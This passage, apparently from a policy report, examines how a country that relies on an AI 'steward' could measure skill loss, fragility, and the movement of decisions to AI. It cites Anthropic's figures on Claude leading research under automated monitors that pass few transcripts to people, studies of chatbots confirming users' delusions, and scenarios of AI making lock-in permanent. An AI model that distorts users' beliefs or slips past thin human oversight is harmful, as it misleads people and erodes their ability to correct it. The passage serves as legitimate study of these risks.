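In at least one well-documented case, an organisation had to recover a skill it had let go. Fogbank is a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. The US government decided in the early 1990s to stop making it and dismantle the plant. It later needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the office that audits the government for Congress, the agency in charge of the warheads lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to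 make it.

The auditors and the agency disagreed about how much knowledge had been lost. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), which includes the agency's side, quotes the auditors' finding that the agency had kept few records from the 1980s and that almost all the staff who knew the process had left. The agency replied that it had never lost the recipe but conceded that the retirements had made a new production line harder to build.

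GAO reports that problems with Fogbank cost $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year, to September 2008. By then the agency was making the material successfully. It had known Fogbank was one of the project's highest risks, and had planned to practise the process in a small pilot plant while it built a new one. But it did not use the pilot plant as planned, and the new plant opened about a year late. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that poor planning and management contributed at least as much to the trouble as the lack of trained staff.

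Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* cites an article from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", and mentions the part an impurity played. Written instructions can easily omit such a detail because their writers may not know that it matters. Estmark's old training manuals could have similar gaps. The only reliable way to find them is to have someone learn from the manuals while an experienced doctor is still there to notice what is missing.

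Fogbank shows that an organisation can recover a skill after more than a decade and after most of its experts have left. It is a weaker guide to how long Estmark's hospitals would need, because Estmark would have to train thousands of doctors while still treating patients. The agency had to recover only one process and could draw on engineers from its other sites and from private companies. We also can't tell from a single success how often such attempts fail.

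### Measuring relearning in Estmark

Estmark can measure relearning directly. Suppose it picks 60 young doctors who have never read scans without the steward. It randomly assigns half to be taught by the last experienced doctors and gives the other half only textbooks and old scans with known diagnoses. All 60 practise full time without AI and take a test every month.

If the learning rate is 0.35 a year, the imitation model predicts that someone who starts with no skill will have 29 percent of full skill after a year. The delegation model, with e at 0.01, predicts less than half a percent. Even if nobody knows the rate, the shape of the learning curve helps tell the models apart. The first quarter of full skill takes more than three times as long to gain as the second in the delegation model, but less time than the second in the imitation model. The testers would have to define zero skill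 carefully, because even an untrained person finds some tumours by guessing.

The gap between the two groups would show how much the retiring teachers matter. If doctors with only textbooks learn almost as fast as those with teachers, the correction window stays open beyond year 12, longer than parliament thought. If they barely improve, Estmark would have to start teaching on a large scale at once. A trial started now, in year 10, would give its first useful results in year 11, while the teachers are still working. The results would probably be too optimistic, because doctors in a real breakdown would have less time to study and would share the teachers with far more colleagues.

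Estmark should also report skill separately for people who still work unaided and for everyone else. Suppose 30 of its 100 grid engineers control local power lines by hand, and all 30 are skilled. Of the 70 who rely on the steward, 30 are skilled. The ministry then moves 15 of the hand controllers to jobs where they use the steward, and replaces them with 15 unskilled engineers who had been relying on it. Average skill and the share of engineers using the steward stay the same. But in the imitation model, at a benefit of 0.6, this swap alone changes the eventual outcome from a return to unaided work to complete dependence.

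## Measuring how badly a failure would spread

Estmark's doctors and engineers would need years to relearn their work, and the steward could fail before they finished. The harm would depend partly on how far the failure spread. Two failures of nearly the same size can do very different amounts of damage, and officials who have prepared for only one size may not know this.

### A test for fragility

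Fragility is the degree to which losses grow faster than the shock that causes them. A power grid is very fragile if losing twice as many power stations cuts off thirty times as many people. If losing twice as many stations cuts off only twice as many people, the grid is not fragile in this sense, though it may still be a poor grid.

Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, proposed a simple test. An assessor picks a shock of size x and a margin d, and then estimates the loss L from the shock itself, from a somewhat larger one and from a somewhat smaller one:

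H = [L(x + d) + L(x − d)] / 2 − L(x)

H is 0 if losses grow in proportion to the shock, because the larger shock then adds as much loss as the smaller one avoids. If H is above 0, the larger shock adds more loss than the smaller one avoids, so losses are higher on average when the size of the shock is misjudged, even if it is as likely to be smaller than expected as larger.

Suppose Estmark's engineers expect a severe storm to knock out 10 percent of the country's generation at once. They simulate that loss on today's grid and on the old one, which had separate regions and reserve plants. They then repeat both simulations with losses of 5 and 15 percent.

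| Generation lost at once | People without power, old grid | People without power, steward's grid |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400,000 | 0 |
| 10% (expected) | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| 15% | 1,200,000 | 6,000,000 |
| H | 0 | 2,800,000 |

In the expected storm, the steward's grid cuts off a quarter as many people as the old one. But averaged over the larger and smaller storms, it cuts off 3 million people, while the old grid cuts off 800,000. An official who tested only the expected storm would miss this. Taleb and Douady, in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (2012), divide this average by the loss from the expected shock, which gives 15 for the steward's grid and 1 for the old one. The ratio can be used to compare a grid with a hospital, though it can become huge just because the expected loss is close to zero.

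A joined grid can behave like this because its regions help each other through small failures but also pass on large ones. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal suffered Europe's most severe blackout in more than two decades. Power stations can hold down the voltage on a grid by absorbing reactive power. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) describes how each station that disconnected stopped absorbing it, which raised the voltage at neighbouring stations, and their protective equipment then disconnected them too.

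Markets can amplify losses in a similar way. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered a trader's unauthorised positions and sold about $70 billion of stock index futures in three days, pushing prices down as it sold. Taleb and colleagues argue that ten sales of $7 billion, spread over weeks or months, would have cost the bank far less.

They also applied the test to 12 large American banks in a simulated slump. Bank 6's main capital ratio fell by 15.1 percentage points, the second-largest fall, while Bank 3's fell by 8.5 points, the seventh-largest. They then tried lowering and raising total growth over the five years by 3 points. With lower growth, Bank 3 lost another 4.0 points, but with higher growth it regained only 2.3. Bank 6 lost about 0.5 points more with lower growth and regained about 0.4 with higher growth. Bank 3 was therefore the more fragile of the two, although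 it lost less in the slump the testers had chosen. Because the slump was hypothetical, the exercise can't show whether the test predicts real losses.

Taleb and colleagues claim only that H ranks things by fragility. They compare it to measuring a child with an inaccurate tape, which gives the wrong height but still shows whether the child is growing. Similarly, a simulation that underestimates every loss may still show that losses accelerate. But if Estmark's simulation leaves out the way one failing station disconnects the next, H will be near zero even though failures can spread. So the steward should not be the only one to write the simulation.

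The size of the shocks tested also matters. If the cascade starts when the grid loses 13 percent of its generation, engineers who tested 8, 10 and 12 percent would miss it. Taleb and colleagues advise repeating the test with other sizes, and admit that there is no rule for when to stop. Larger shocks can mislead too. Suppose a 20 percent loss would black out all ten million people in Estmark. With 15 percent as the expected shock, H is then a falsely reassuring −900,000. It is negative only because a blackout cannot affect more than the whole population. Parliament should therefore always see the losses alongside H.

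### Slow recovery as a warning sign

The fragility test needs a simulation of the failure, but *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes warning signs that an assessor might find in ordinary records without knowing how the system works. The paper covers systems that can shift suddenly from one state to another, including ecosystems, financial markets and the climate.

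Dakos (2011), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, pictures such a system as a ball in a valley, with another valley beyond the hill. A shallow lake, for example, is bistable, meaning it can stay either clear or murky. As fertiliser washes into a clear lake, the clear state's valley shrinks until a small push can send the ball into the other one. Before that happens, the valley usually gets flatter, so the ball takes longer to roll back after each push. Researchers call this slower recovery critical slowing down.

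Suppose Estmark tracks how far the number of patients waiting for operations is above or below normal. Disturbances such as flu seasons keep changing this difference, and hospitals bring it back towards zero at a rate k. One year after a disturbance, a share exp(−k) of it remains. In the simplest model, random disturbances of strength s keep arriving, and the waiting list then has

- a variance of s²/(2k), and
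- a correlation of exp(−k) between one year's figure and the next.

If k falls from 1 to 0.2 a year, the variance rises fivefold, because old backlogs remain when new ones arrive. The correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.82. The average waiting list can stay the same.

With 20 yearly figures, Estmark could not rely on either sign. The standard error of a correlation r from n observations is roughly √((1 − r²)/n), which is 0.21 when r is 0.37 and n is 20. Estimates from short records also tend to be too low, by about 0.17 on average when the true correlation is 0.82. An estimate of 0.6 could easily come from healthy hospitals or from failing ones. The variance is no easier to estimate, because 20 figures with a correlation of 0.82 contain about as much information about it as four independent figures.

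Weekly figures would help less than one might expect, because the number of recoveries the record covers matters most. At a rate of 0.2 a year, a backlog takes five years to shrink to 37 percent of its size, so a 20-year record covers only four such periods. A power grid settles within seconds or minutes, so a single day of data covers a great many recoveries. In simulations of standard test grids, *Critical slowing-down as indicator of approach to the loss of stability* (2013) found that slow recovery was detectable near the point of collapse, even with limited measurements. Estmark could therefore use this sign for its grid much sooner than for its hospitals.

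### Tests on lakes, beehives and ocean currents

One of the best results comes from an experiment on a whole lake. Over three years, researchers gradually added predatory fish to destabilise the food web and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports warning signs more than a year before the change was complete. However, the researchers were causing the shift, so they knew where to look and roughly when.

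A recent attempt to use the same signs on honeybees was less successful. Other researchers had proposed identifying colonies at risk of collapse by monitoring the temperature inside hives, which sensors can record without disturbing the bees. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on ten hives in northern Italy. Five were heavily infested with parasitic mites and eventually collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived.

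They scored each indicator by how well it separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Indicator | Daily temperatures | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising correlation between successive readings | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Average temperature, the simplest indicator, did best, but ten hives are very few. If each hive counts as one case, chance would typically shift a score by about 0.19 in either direction, so the scores can't show that average temperature works or that variance and correlation are useless. Proverbio and colleagues accept that an earlier study may have got better results from one of these indicators because of differences in climate, measurement or what was harming the bees. They also think even an imperfect alert a month ahead could help beekeepers.

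Their simulations are stronger evidence against the proposal. A year of simulated data on colony size produced no lasting significant signal, however often they sampled it. In a 10,000-day simulation, the signals became detectable after about 1,600 days, or more than four years. Mites and the virus they spread can destroy a real colony within one or two years. Temperature was also a poor substitute for counting bees, since some colonies shrank for months while their hives stayed just as warm.

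Climate scientists disagree about the same signs in the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) estimated that it would collapse around 2057 if emissions continued as usual. They described about 150 years of indirect observations as only marginally sufficient for such a warning. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) found a loss of stability in part of the North Atlantic in both measurements and climate models, which supports their concern.

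Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2023), in *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course*, also believe the circulation is heading for a collapse, but they don't trust the statistical signs to reveal it. In their simulation, those signs changed depending on which period before the collapse they analysed. They prefer to track how much fresh water the currents carry across the southern edge of the Atlantic. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, adds that the circulation might weaken in stages, in which case it is hard to tell from the signs whether a partial or a full collapse will follow, or when. In *Predicting tipping points* (2026), he points out that nobody can check the method against earlier collapses of this kind. Warning signs for an AI steward can't be checked against earlier collapses either.

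### When recovery gives the wrong warning

Apparent signs of slow recovery can be false alarms. The review *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that variance and correlation can rise without any approaching shift, and that such indicators are often unreliable for forecasting. In Estmark, a run of bad flu seasons would make the waiting list more variable even if the hospitals recovered as fast as ever.

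Warning signals can also miss a shift. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) warned that variance may not rise before a shift, and that some kinds of sudden shift give no warning. An assessor may also be watching the wrong part of the system, since stable parts can hide the growing fluctuations in an unstable one. For this reason, *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) concludes that the lack of a clear signal is not evidence of safety.

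These signs are also reliable only when conditions change slowly, because a sudden shock can make a system collapse even if it was recovering quickly the day before. This is the most serious limit for Estmark, where a cyberattack or a faulty update could stop the steward within minutes. A steward that clears every backlog in days will also keep k high until it stops, however badly the staff would cope without it.

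A correct warning can still lead to the wrong response, as it did in Spain. Twice in the half hour before the 2025 blackout, power oscillated across the European grid for several minutes. Oscillations that die away slowly are a form of slow recovery. Spanish operators responded by reducing exports to France and switching on 11 more transmission lines. According to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), the extra lines damped the oscillations but raised the already excessive voltage. *Reassessing Clean Power 2030 Pathway Using Real Time Records* (2026), drawing on an analysis by the engineer Bialek, attributes the blackout to uncontrolled voltage, not the oscillations.

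### Depending on a few AI models

A shared AI model can turn scattered small failures into one big failure. Suppose Estmark has ten hospital regions, and the AI system in each is down one day in a hundred. Enough doctors can work unaided to cover two regions at a time. If every region has its own provider and the outages are unrelated, three or more regions will be down together about once in 24 years. If all ten use the same provider, all ten are down together three or four days a year, and eight have no cover. Each region's outage record looks the same in both cases, so the health ministry has to count how many regions fail together.

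Buying from several companies doesn't guarantee that their products will fail independently. Two products might run on the same underlying model or in the same data centre. Even separate models may make the same mistakes if their makers trained them on similar data. Suppose two models each miss 3 percent of tumours. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 0.09 percent of tumours. If they share two-thirds of their mistakes, both miss 2 percent, about 22 times as many. A second model that nearly always agrees with the first is therefore a poor safeguard, however accurate it is. Testers can measure the overlap by giving both models the same old scans and counting the tumours that neither finds.

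Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argue that AI safety research has neglected this kind of dependence. They use "AI lock-in" to mean that people rely on AI so much that they lose skills and can no longer function independently, which leaves society vulnerable when the AI becomes unavailable or someone tampers with it. This differs from the lock-in of values, rulers or institutions, though Estmark has both problems. The researchers believe AI lock-in has already begun for individuals, societies and countries, and that service disruptions or conflicts between states could make its effects far worse.

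Their argument rests on detailed scenarios, from one person's fading skills to the failure of national infrastructure. Scenarios can show how a failure might spread, but not how much work would stop. To measure that, Estmark could treat every real outage as an experiment. When the system fails in one region, officials could compare the changes in patients treated and errors made there with the changes in a region where it kept running. A flu season that affected both regions would not distort the result. This works only while regions have different providers, because a shared outage leaves no region unaffected.

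One short outage would probably make the hospitals look more resilient than they are, since staff can postpone most work for an hour. It also gives only one point on the curve of losses, and the fragility test needs three. Suppose outages of one, two and three days cause 2, 10 and 60 extra deaths. If the expected outage is two days, H is (2 + 60)/2 − 10, or 21 deaths. Estmark might have to wait many years for three suitable outages, though planned withdrawal drills could supply some of the points.

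### Egypt before 2011

*State Fragility*, another IMF paper, extends Taleb's idea to countries and defines a fragile state as one whose economy or political system responds disproportionately to shocks. In January 2011, mass protests overthrew Tunisia's government. Within weeks the protests spread to Egypt, where President Hosni Mubarak lost power in February after nearly 30 years.

Egypt's outcome indicators had shown little sign of the coming uprising. Income per head rose from $4,762 in 2005 to $6,367 in 2010, according to USSEE's *Growth of GDP and Discontent in Egypt and Tunisia*. *Unhappy Development*, a 2015 World Bank paper by Arampatzi, Burger and colleagues, reports that poverty, hunger, and child and maternal deaths had been falling across the region. Even an index designed to identify failing states ranked Tunisia 118th of 177 countries in 2010, among the more stable ones. The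 uprisings surprised most economists, political scientists and policymakers.

Meanwhile, the polling company Gallup had been asking people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. It counts people as "thriving" if they rate their present life at least 7 and expect at least 8 in five years. The share of Egyptians who were thriving fell from 29 percent in 2005 to 12 percent in 2010. HuffPost's *Egyptian, Tunisian Well-Being Dropped As GDP Rose* dates the largest fall to 2007–2008, more than two years before the uprising. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 Egyptians a year at first and 2,000 in 2009 and 2010. Clifton and Morales, in *Egyptians', Tunisians' Well-Being Plummets Despite GDP Gains*, give a margin of error of 2.5 points for the later surveys, so sampling error can't explain the 17-point fall. But they published this comparison only after the protests had begun.

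Part of the explanation may be that income per head was the wrong measure of income. Gallup's *Egypt* reports that only the richest fifth rated their lives better in 2010 than in 2009. Arampatzi and colleagues note that food and energy had become more expensive, which standard measures of inflation and poverty often don't fully capture. A good record of what typical households could afford might have revealed some of the trouble, but it would not have revealed all of it, because people were also unhappy about corruption and the lack of good jobs. The share of Egyptians satisfied with their personal freedom fell from 77 percent in 2005 to 47 percent in 2010.

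The case suggests that asking people about their lives can reveal a weakness that income and mortality figures miss. But one case can't show how often a fall in people's ratings of their lives leads to an uprising. According to the World Bank, most Arab countries grew richer and less happy between 2005 and 2010, and several of their governments survived. A low rating doesn't always bring down a government either. Gallup found only 2 percent of people thriving in Cambodia in 2011, and its government stayed in power. Tunisia's uprising also gave Egyptians an example to follow. If it had failed, Egypt's might never have started, and the same survey results would now look like a false alarm.

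Witte, Burger and Ianchovichina (2020) give the idea firmer support in *Subjective Well‐Being and Peaceful Uprisings*. They analysed 119 countries from 2007 to 2014 and found that dissatisfaction with life made peaceful uprisings more common, but not violent ones. This is an average effect, so a government can't use it to work out how many false alarms to expect if it treats every fall in life satisfaction ratings as a warning.

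Estmark should still run such surveys, with interviewers who don't work for the steward, because they are cheap and could reveal discontent early. They would be much less useful against lock-in, because contented people may keep rating their lives highly after it has happened.

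## Tracking where decisions and resources are moving

Estmark's trajectory, meaning where its decisions, resources and capacities are moving and how fast, is a better guide to lock-in than surveys are. The movement of money is the easiest to track, provided the accounts cover what the country owns as well as what it earns.

### Why income can rise while wealth falls

A country's income is a flow, like a year's catch of cod, while its wealth is the stock of everything that will let it earn and live well later. In *Inclusive National Accounts*, Dasgupta (2011) gives the example of a country that grows by building factories and roads while it uses up its forests, wetlands and groundwater.

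Dasgupta counts much more as wealth than ordinary accounts do, including people's skills and health, scientific knowledge, nature, and institutions such as courts. Ordinary accounts commonly treat teachers' salaries as current consumption, which he calls bad practice. If Estmark closes a course in reading scans, these accounts show lower spending but no lost asset. He also notes that people need the right skills to use existing knowledge. Estmark's medical textbooks therefore lose value as the doctors who can apply them retire.

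Arrow, Dasgupta and Mäler (2003), in *Evaluating Projects and Assessing Sustainable Development in Imperfect Economies*, give a test that combines all these stocks. Let K₁ to Kₙ be the amounts of each kind of capital, and let p₁ to pₙ be their social values. The social value of a machine or a skill is how much one more unit would add to the well-being of everyone alive now and later. Economists call it a shadow price, and it can differ greatly from the market price. Over a short period,

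change in wealth = p₁ΔK₁ + p₂ΔK₂ + … + pₙΔKₙ.

If the sum is negative, the country is living partly at the expense of its future. The social values rest on a forecast of how the economy will really develop, including the government's mistakes, so an assessor can apply the test without first deciding whether the steward governs well. Dasgupta and Mäler (2001), in *Intertemporal Welfare Economics in Imperfect Economies*, show that the test works in this form if the population is constant. If the population changes, they use wealth per person and assume that doubling every input would double output.

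Wealth can also change while every stock stays the same. Dasgupta points out that a country that imports oil gets poorer as the world price rises. If Estmark bought its steward from a foreign company that kept raising the price, it would get poorer in the same way.

### A year in Estmark's accounts

In year 5, Estmark's income rose by 10 billion crowns to 360 billion. Part of the increase came from doctors treating patients in the hours they had once spent reading scans and teaching others to read them.

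An assessor could measure the doctors' unaided skill in doctor-years by adding up the working years left to those who can practice without the steward. If 10,000 such doctors each work for a year and medical schools train nobody to replace them, the total falls by 10,000 doctor-years.

To put a value on a doctor-year, suppose the steward has a 2 percent chance each year of failing for several months. Each of these doctors would save four lives in such a failure. Estmark values a life at 5 million crowns when it decides which roads to make safer, so a doctor-year would be worth 0.02 × 4 × 5 million, or 400,000 crowns.

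| Kind of capital | Change in year 5 | Change in wealth (crowns) |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, power stations and machines | New investment minus wear and tear | +5 billion |
| Forests and farmland | Felling and soil loss | −2 billion |
| Doctors' unaided skill | −10,000 doctor-years at 400,000 each | −4 billion |
| Total | | −1 billion |

Income rose by about 3 percent, while wealth fell. But the fall in wealth depends on the 2 percent yearly chance of failure, which is a guess. At 1 percent, the lost skill would be worth 2 billion crowns and wealth would have risen by 1 billion. The steward's own record isn't enough to determine the risk, since even ten years without a failure are compatible with a risk of up to 26 percent a year. At that risk, the skill lost in year 5 would be worth 52 billion crowns. The assessor could instead report that wealth fell if the yearly chance of failure was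 above 1.5 percent. Parliament can then ask engineers whether they would bet on a lower figure.

A skill also becomes more valuable as it gets rarer. While Estmark had plenty of doctors who could work unaided, losing one made little difference. The last few who can still teach the skill are worth far more, so an assessor who used year 5's value in year 11 would greatly underestimate the loss. With fixed values, enough new data centres could also make up for the loss of every doctor. Parliament should therefore see the separate stocks as well as the total. *Indicators of welfare improvement and sustainability* calls this kind of total genuine savings and describes it as a weaker guide to whether a country can sustain its present level of well-being forever.

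Option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known, is even harder to measure. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that voters will want different budget weights within ten years, and that the change would then be worth 30 billion crowns to them. Keeping the change possible is worth 3 billion crowns today. But that estimate depends on which weights are used to value the change. Under the steward's present weights, any other budget is worse, so the ability to switch is worth nothing. Accounts that use those weights therefore can't show a loss when voters lose the power to replace them.

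### Indicators of who decides

The value of human influence is hard to estimate, so it makes sense to track the influence directly. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics. For each one, the table adds what Estmark might count and one way that figure could mislead.

| Indicator | What Estmark could count | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | Payments for AI's work, separate from wages and from other capital | It can fall when AI gets cheaper |
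| Share of major decisions made by AI | Budgets, hospital closures and power stations that the steward chose | The result depends on what counts as major |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Purchases that no person approved | Someone who approves 10,000 purchases a day is hardly supervising them |
| AI-made culture | Share of the most popular films, songs and news made mainly by AI | A person may still have made the creative choices |
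| Complexity of laws | Length and number of cross-references | A short law can leave everything to the steward |

The first two measures, AI's share of GDP and the steward's share of decisions, need particular care. Suppose the steward does work that would take people 20 million hours, at 50 crowns an hour, and later does ten times as much at 4 crowns an hour. Payments for AI fall from 1 billion crowns to 800 million, so AI's share of GDP may fall even though people have handed over far more work. Suppose also that the steward makes 9,900 of the 10,000 spending decisions in a year, while ministers make the 100 largest, which cover 80 percent of the money. The steward's share is 99 percent by number but 20 percent by value. The 20 percent understates the steward's role if ministers only choose from options it has prepared.

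Kulveit and colleagues also want to track AI's involvement in lobbying, because lobbying turns economic power into political power. They suggest measuring how well traditional democratic methods still influence outcomes, and this indicator comes closest to the harm itself. They have not tested any of these indicators, and they consider it an open research question what levels would mean that human influence is in critical danger.

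### Separating help from displacement

Most of these figures measure how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that such figures don't distinguish uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. Programmers who let AI write all their code may simply be getting more done. A comment on the post gives the example of a piano, which lets musicians compose things they couldn't with their voice alone.

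The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given job. Researchers could also adapt formal measures of power, which roughly count how many different goals someone could achieve. These measures are flawed because they include goals that someone could achieve in principle but has no idea how to achieve. The post gives the example of a person who owns a remote control for the universe with no labels on its buttons.

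One remedy is therefore to test whether people can predict what a system will do. Each year, an assessor could give Estmark's finance officials 20 proposed changes to the budget weights and ask which hospitals would gain or lose money. The steward would then calculate the results. If officials got 16 right in year 2 and only 6 in year 10, they would have lost much of their ability to steer the steward, even if they used it no more than before. The score might have dropped because the steward had become more complicated, not because the officials had become worse at predicting it, but their influence would have shrunk in either case.

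The post also proposes asking people whether they feel disempowered and testing whether human reviewers notice bad decisions. Self-reports are the weaker measure, because some evidence from conversations with AI suggests that people don't always notice when they have given up their own judgement.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic or with academic groups, call people situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not truly their own, or act against their own values. Under this definition, losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is no less empowered. A study of this kind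 therefore could not replace Estmark's tests of its doctors.

A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the study mainly measures disempowerment potential, meaning a conversation's potential to lead to one of these outcomes. Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model, rated this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic gives the rates of severe cases in a plain-language summary.

| Type of distortion | Example of a severe case | Severe cases |
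|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily. The rates also vary widely by topic. Around 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

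The rates are also less precise than they look. In a check against human ratings, over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. But moderate distortion of beliefs was about five times as common as severe distortion. If the model had rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, these mistakes would make up more than half of the cases it rated severe.

The researchers looked for signs that people had acted on what the AI told them. They found that people acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and took actions they seemed to regret in 0.018 percent. These are probably underestimates, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong.

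To study change over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. This was partly because people talked more about risky topics, but the share also rose within those topics.

It is still unclear whether AI use became more disempowering, because the people who give ratings may have changed. Better models can also raise the share by making fewer ordinary mistakes. Suppose 300 of 10,000 rated conversations are potentially disempowering, and 5,000 are complaints about basic errors. If a better model prevents 4,000 of the complaints, the share rises from 3 to 5 percent, although the number of potentially disempowering conversations is still 300. Estmark could avoid this problem by drawing a random sample of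 all conversations every year and rating them with the same method.

People gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that people had acted on the AI's value judgements or scripts, but people who appeared to have acted on false beliefs still gave good ratings. A steward that learned from citizens' approval could therefore learn to take over more of their judgement, and approval would be a poor warning that this was happening.

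The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't follow a person who gradually asks for more help over a year. It also concerns people who chose to ask an AI for advice, whereas Estmark's citizens can't choose whether the steward runs their hospitals.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. The company has also started to measure how much of its own research it has handed over, and it published an index in September. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August.

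The index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL3, the AI collaborates under close human direction. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic rated its own work from internal messages and documents, which avoids relying on employees' estimates of how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses an earlier Anthropic report, refers to research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated estimates of this kind from surveys. But outsiders can't check the ratings without seeing the records. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators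 access comparable to its employees'.

An index that records only whether a person supervises AI agents would miss a decline in how much of the agents' work that person looks at. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them, or roughly one in 2,000, to people. The people who set the tasks also see some of the results, and the flagging may pick out the right 50.

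Two figures are also too few for a forecast. If the February share was 1 percent and grows by the same number of percentage points every month, Claude will lead all the work about 18 months after August. If the share instead keeps doubling at the same pace, Claude will reach that point two and a half months after August. Neither trend has to continue, since the remaining tasks may be harder to hand over. METR adds that AI could speed up research substantially before it automates all of it. An assessor who waited for the first work at AL5 might therefore miss an important earlier speedup.

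The scale is the useful part for Estmark. A ministry could use it to rate a random sample of its decisions from AL0 to AL5 every six months. Someone who works for neither the ministry nor the steward should do the rating and record how much time a person spent on each decision.

### How advanced AI could make lock-in last

It is more worrying for AI to make a growing share of decisions if people can't later take those decisions back. In the past, every government eventually changed. In 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* that advanced AI could remove most of the causes of such change. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, they mean AI that can do the work people do.

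An AI doesn't age as human rulers do, so it need not give way to successors who want different things, and people could store its goals as digital data with very little risk of damage. Suppose an archive keeps three copies of a text and compares them regularly. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error at a given letter between checks, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about three in a million. With five copies, the chance that most are wrong is about one in a hundred million.

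Later judges can read a constitution differently even when its text is perfectly preserved. But an institution could keep an unchanged copy of the AI that first understood its aims, and consult it whenever a new question arose. The aims would then survive changes in language, circumstances, and what most people value.

Rulers also fall when soldiers, officials or workers refuse to obey. AI systems could do those people's jobs, and their makers could test each system for loyalty before copying it. A rebellion would then no longer shut down the power stations or split the army.

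For the longest kind of lock-in, lasting millions of years or more, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up and that can defend itself. They also assume that people can make AI reliably pursue the goals they give it, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. They claim that such a lock-in would be technically possible, but say little about how likely it is. Estmark is one country among many and still has foreign rivals. It could be locked in for decades without meeting these conditions, but pressure from its neighbours might still end the lock-in.

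People's beliefs could also become fixed without any ruler wanting it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Tianyi Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which AI models learn beliefs from what people write and repeat them to users. Users then write text that reflects these beliefs, and the next models learn from it.

A simple calculation shows how this could reduce the variety of opinions. Suppose a steward always gives the average opinion, and everyone moves a tenth of the way towards it each year. After ten years, differences of opinion are about a third as large (0.9¹⁰ is 0.35). The average hasn't moved, so if it was wrong at the start, it is still wrong, and fewer people will argue against it. The more people also learn from their own experience, the less this happens.

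Qiu and colleagues tested the idea in simulations and in records of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. They found lasting drops in the diversity of what people wrote after new versions came out. This fits the hypothesis, but new versions also attract new users with other interests, which could also explain the drops. *Who's in Charge?* reports that the AI most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with what the user already thought, which could leave people with more varied delusions instead of one shared error. Estmark should therefore track both how much opinions differ and how often people change them in response to evidence.

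### Whether people would resist

*Why do we need social singularity?* argues that scenarios in which people gradually lose influence leave out conflict, and describe feedback that worsens the loss but hardly any that would slow it. People who lost out to new technology have fought back before. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so the paper predicts many separate paths instead of one worldwide decline.

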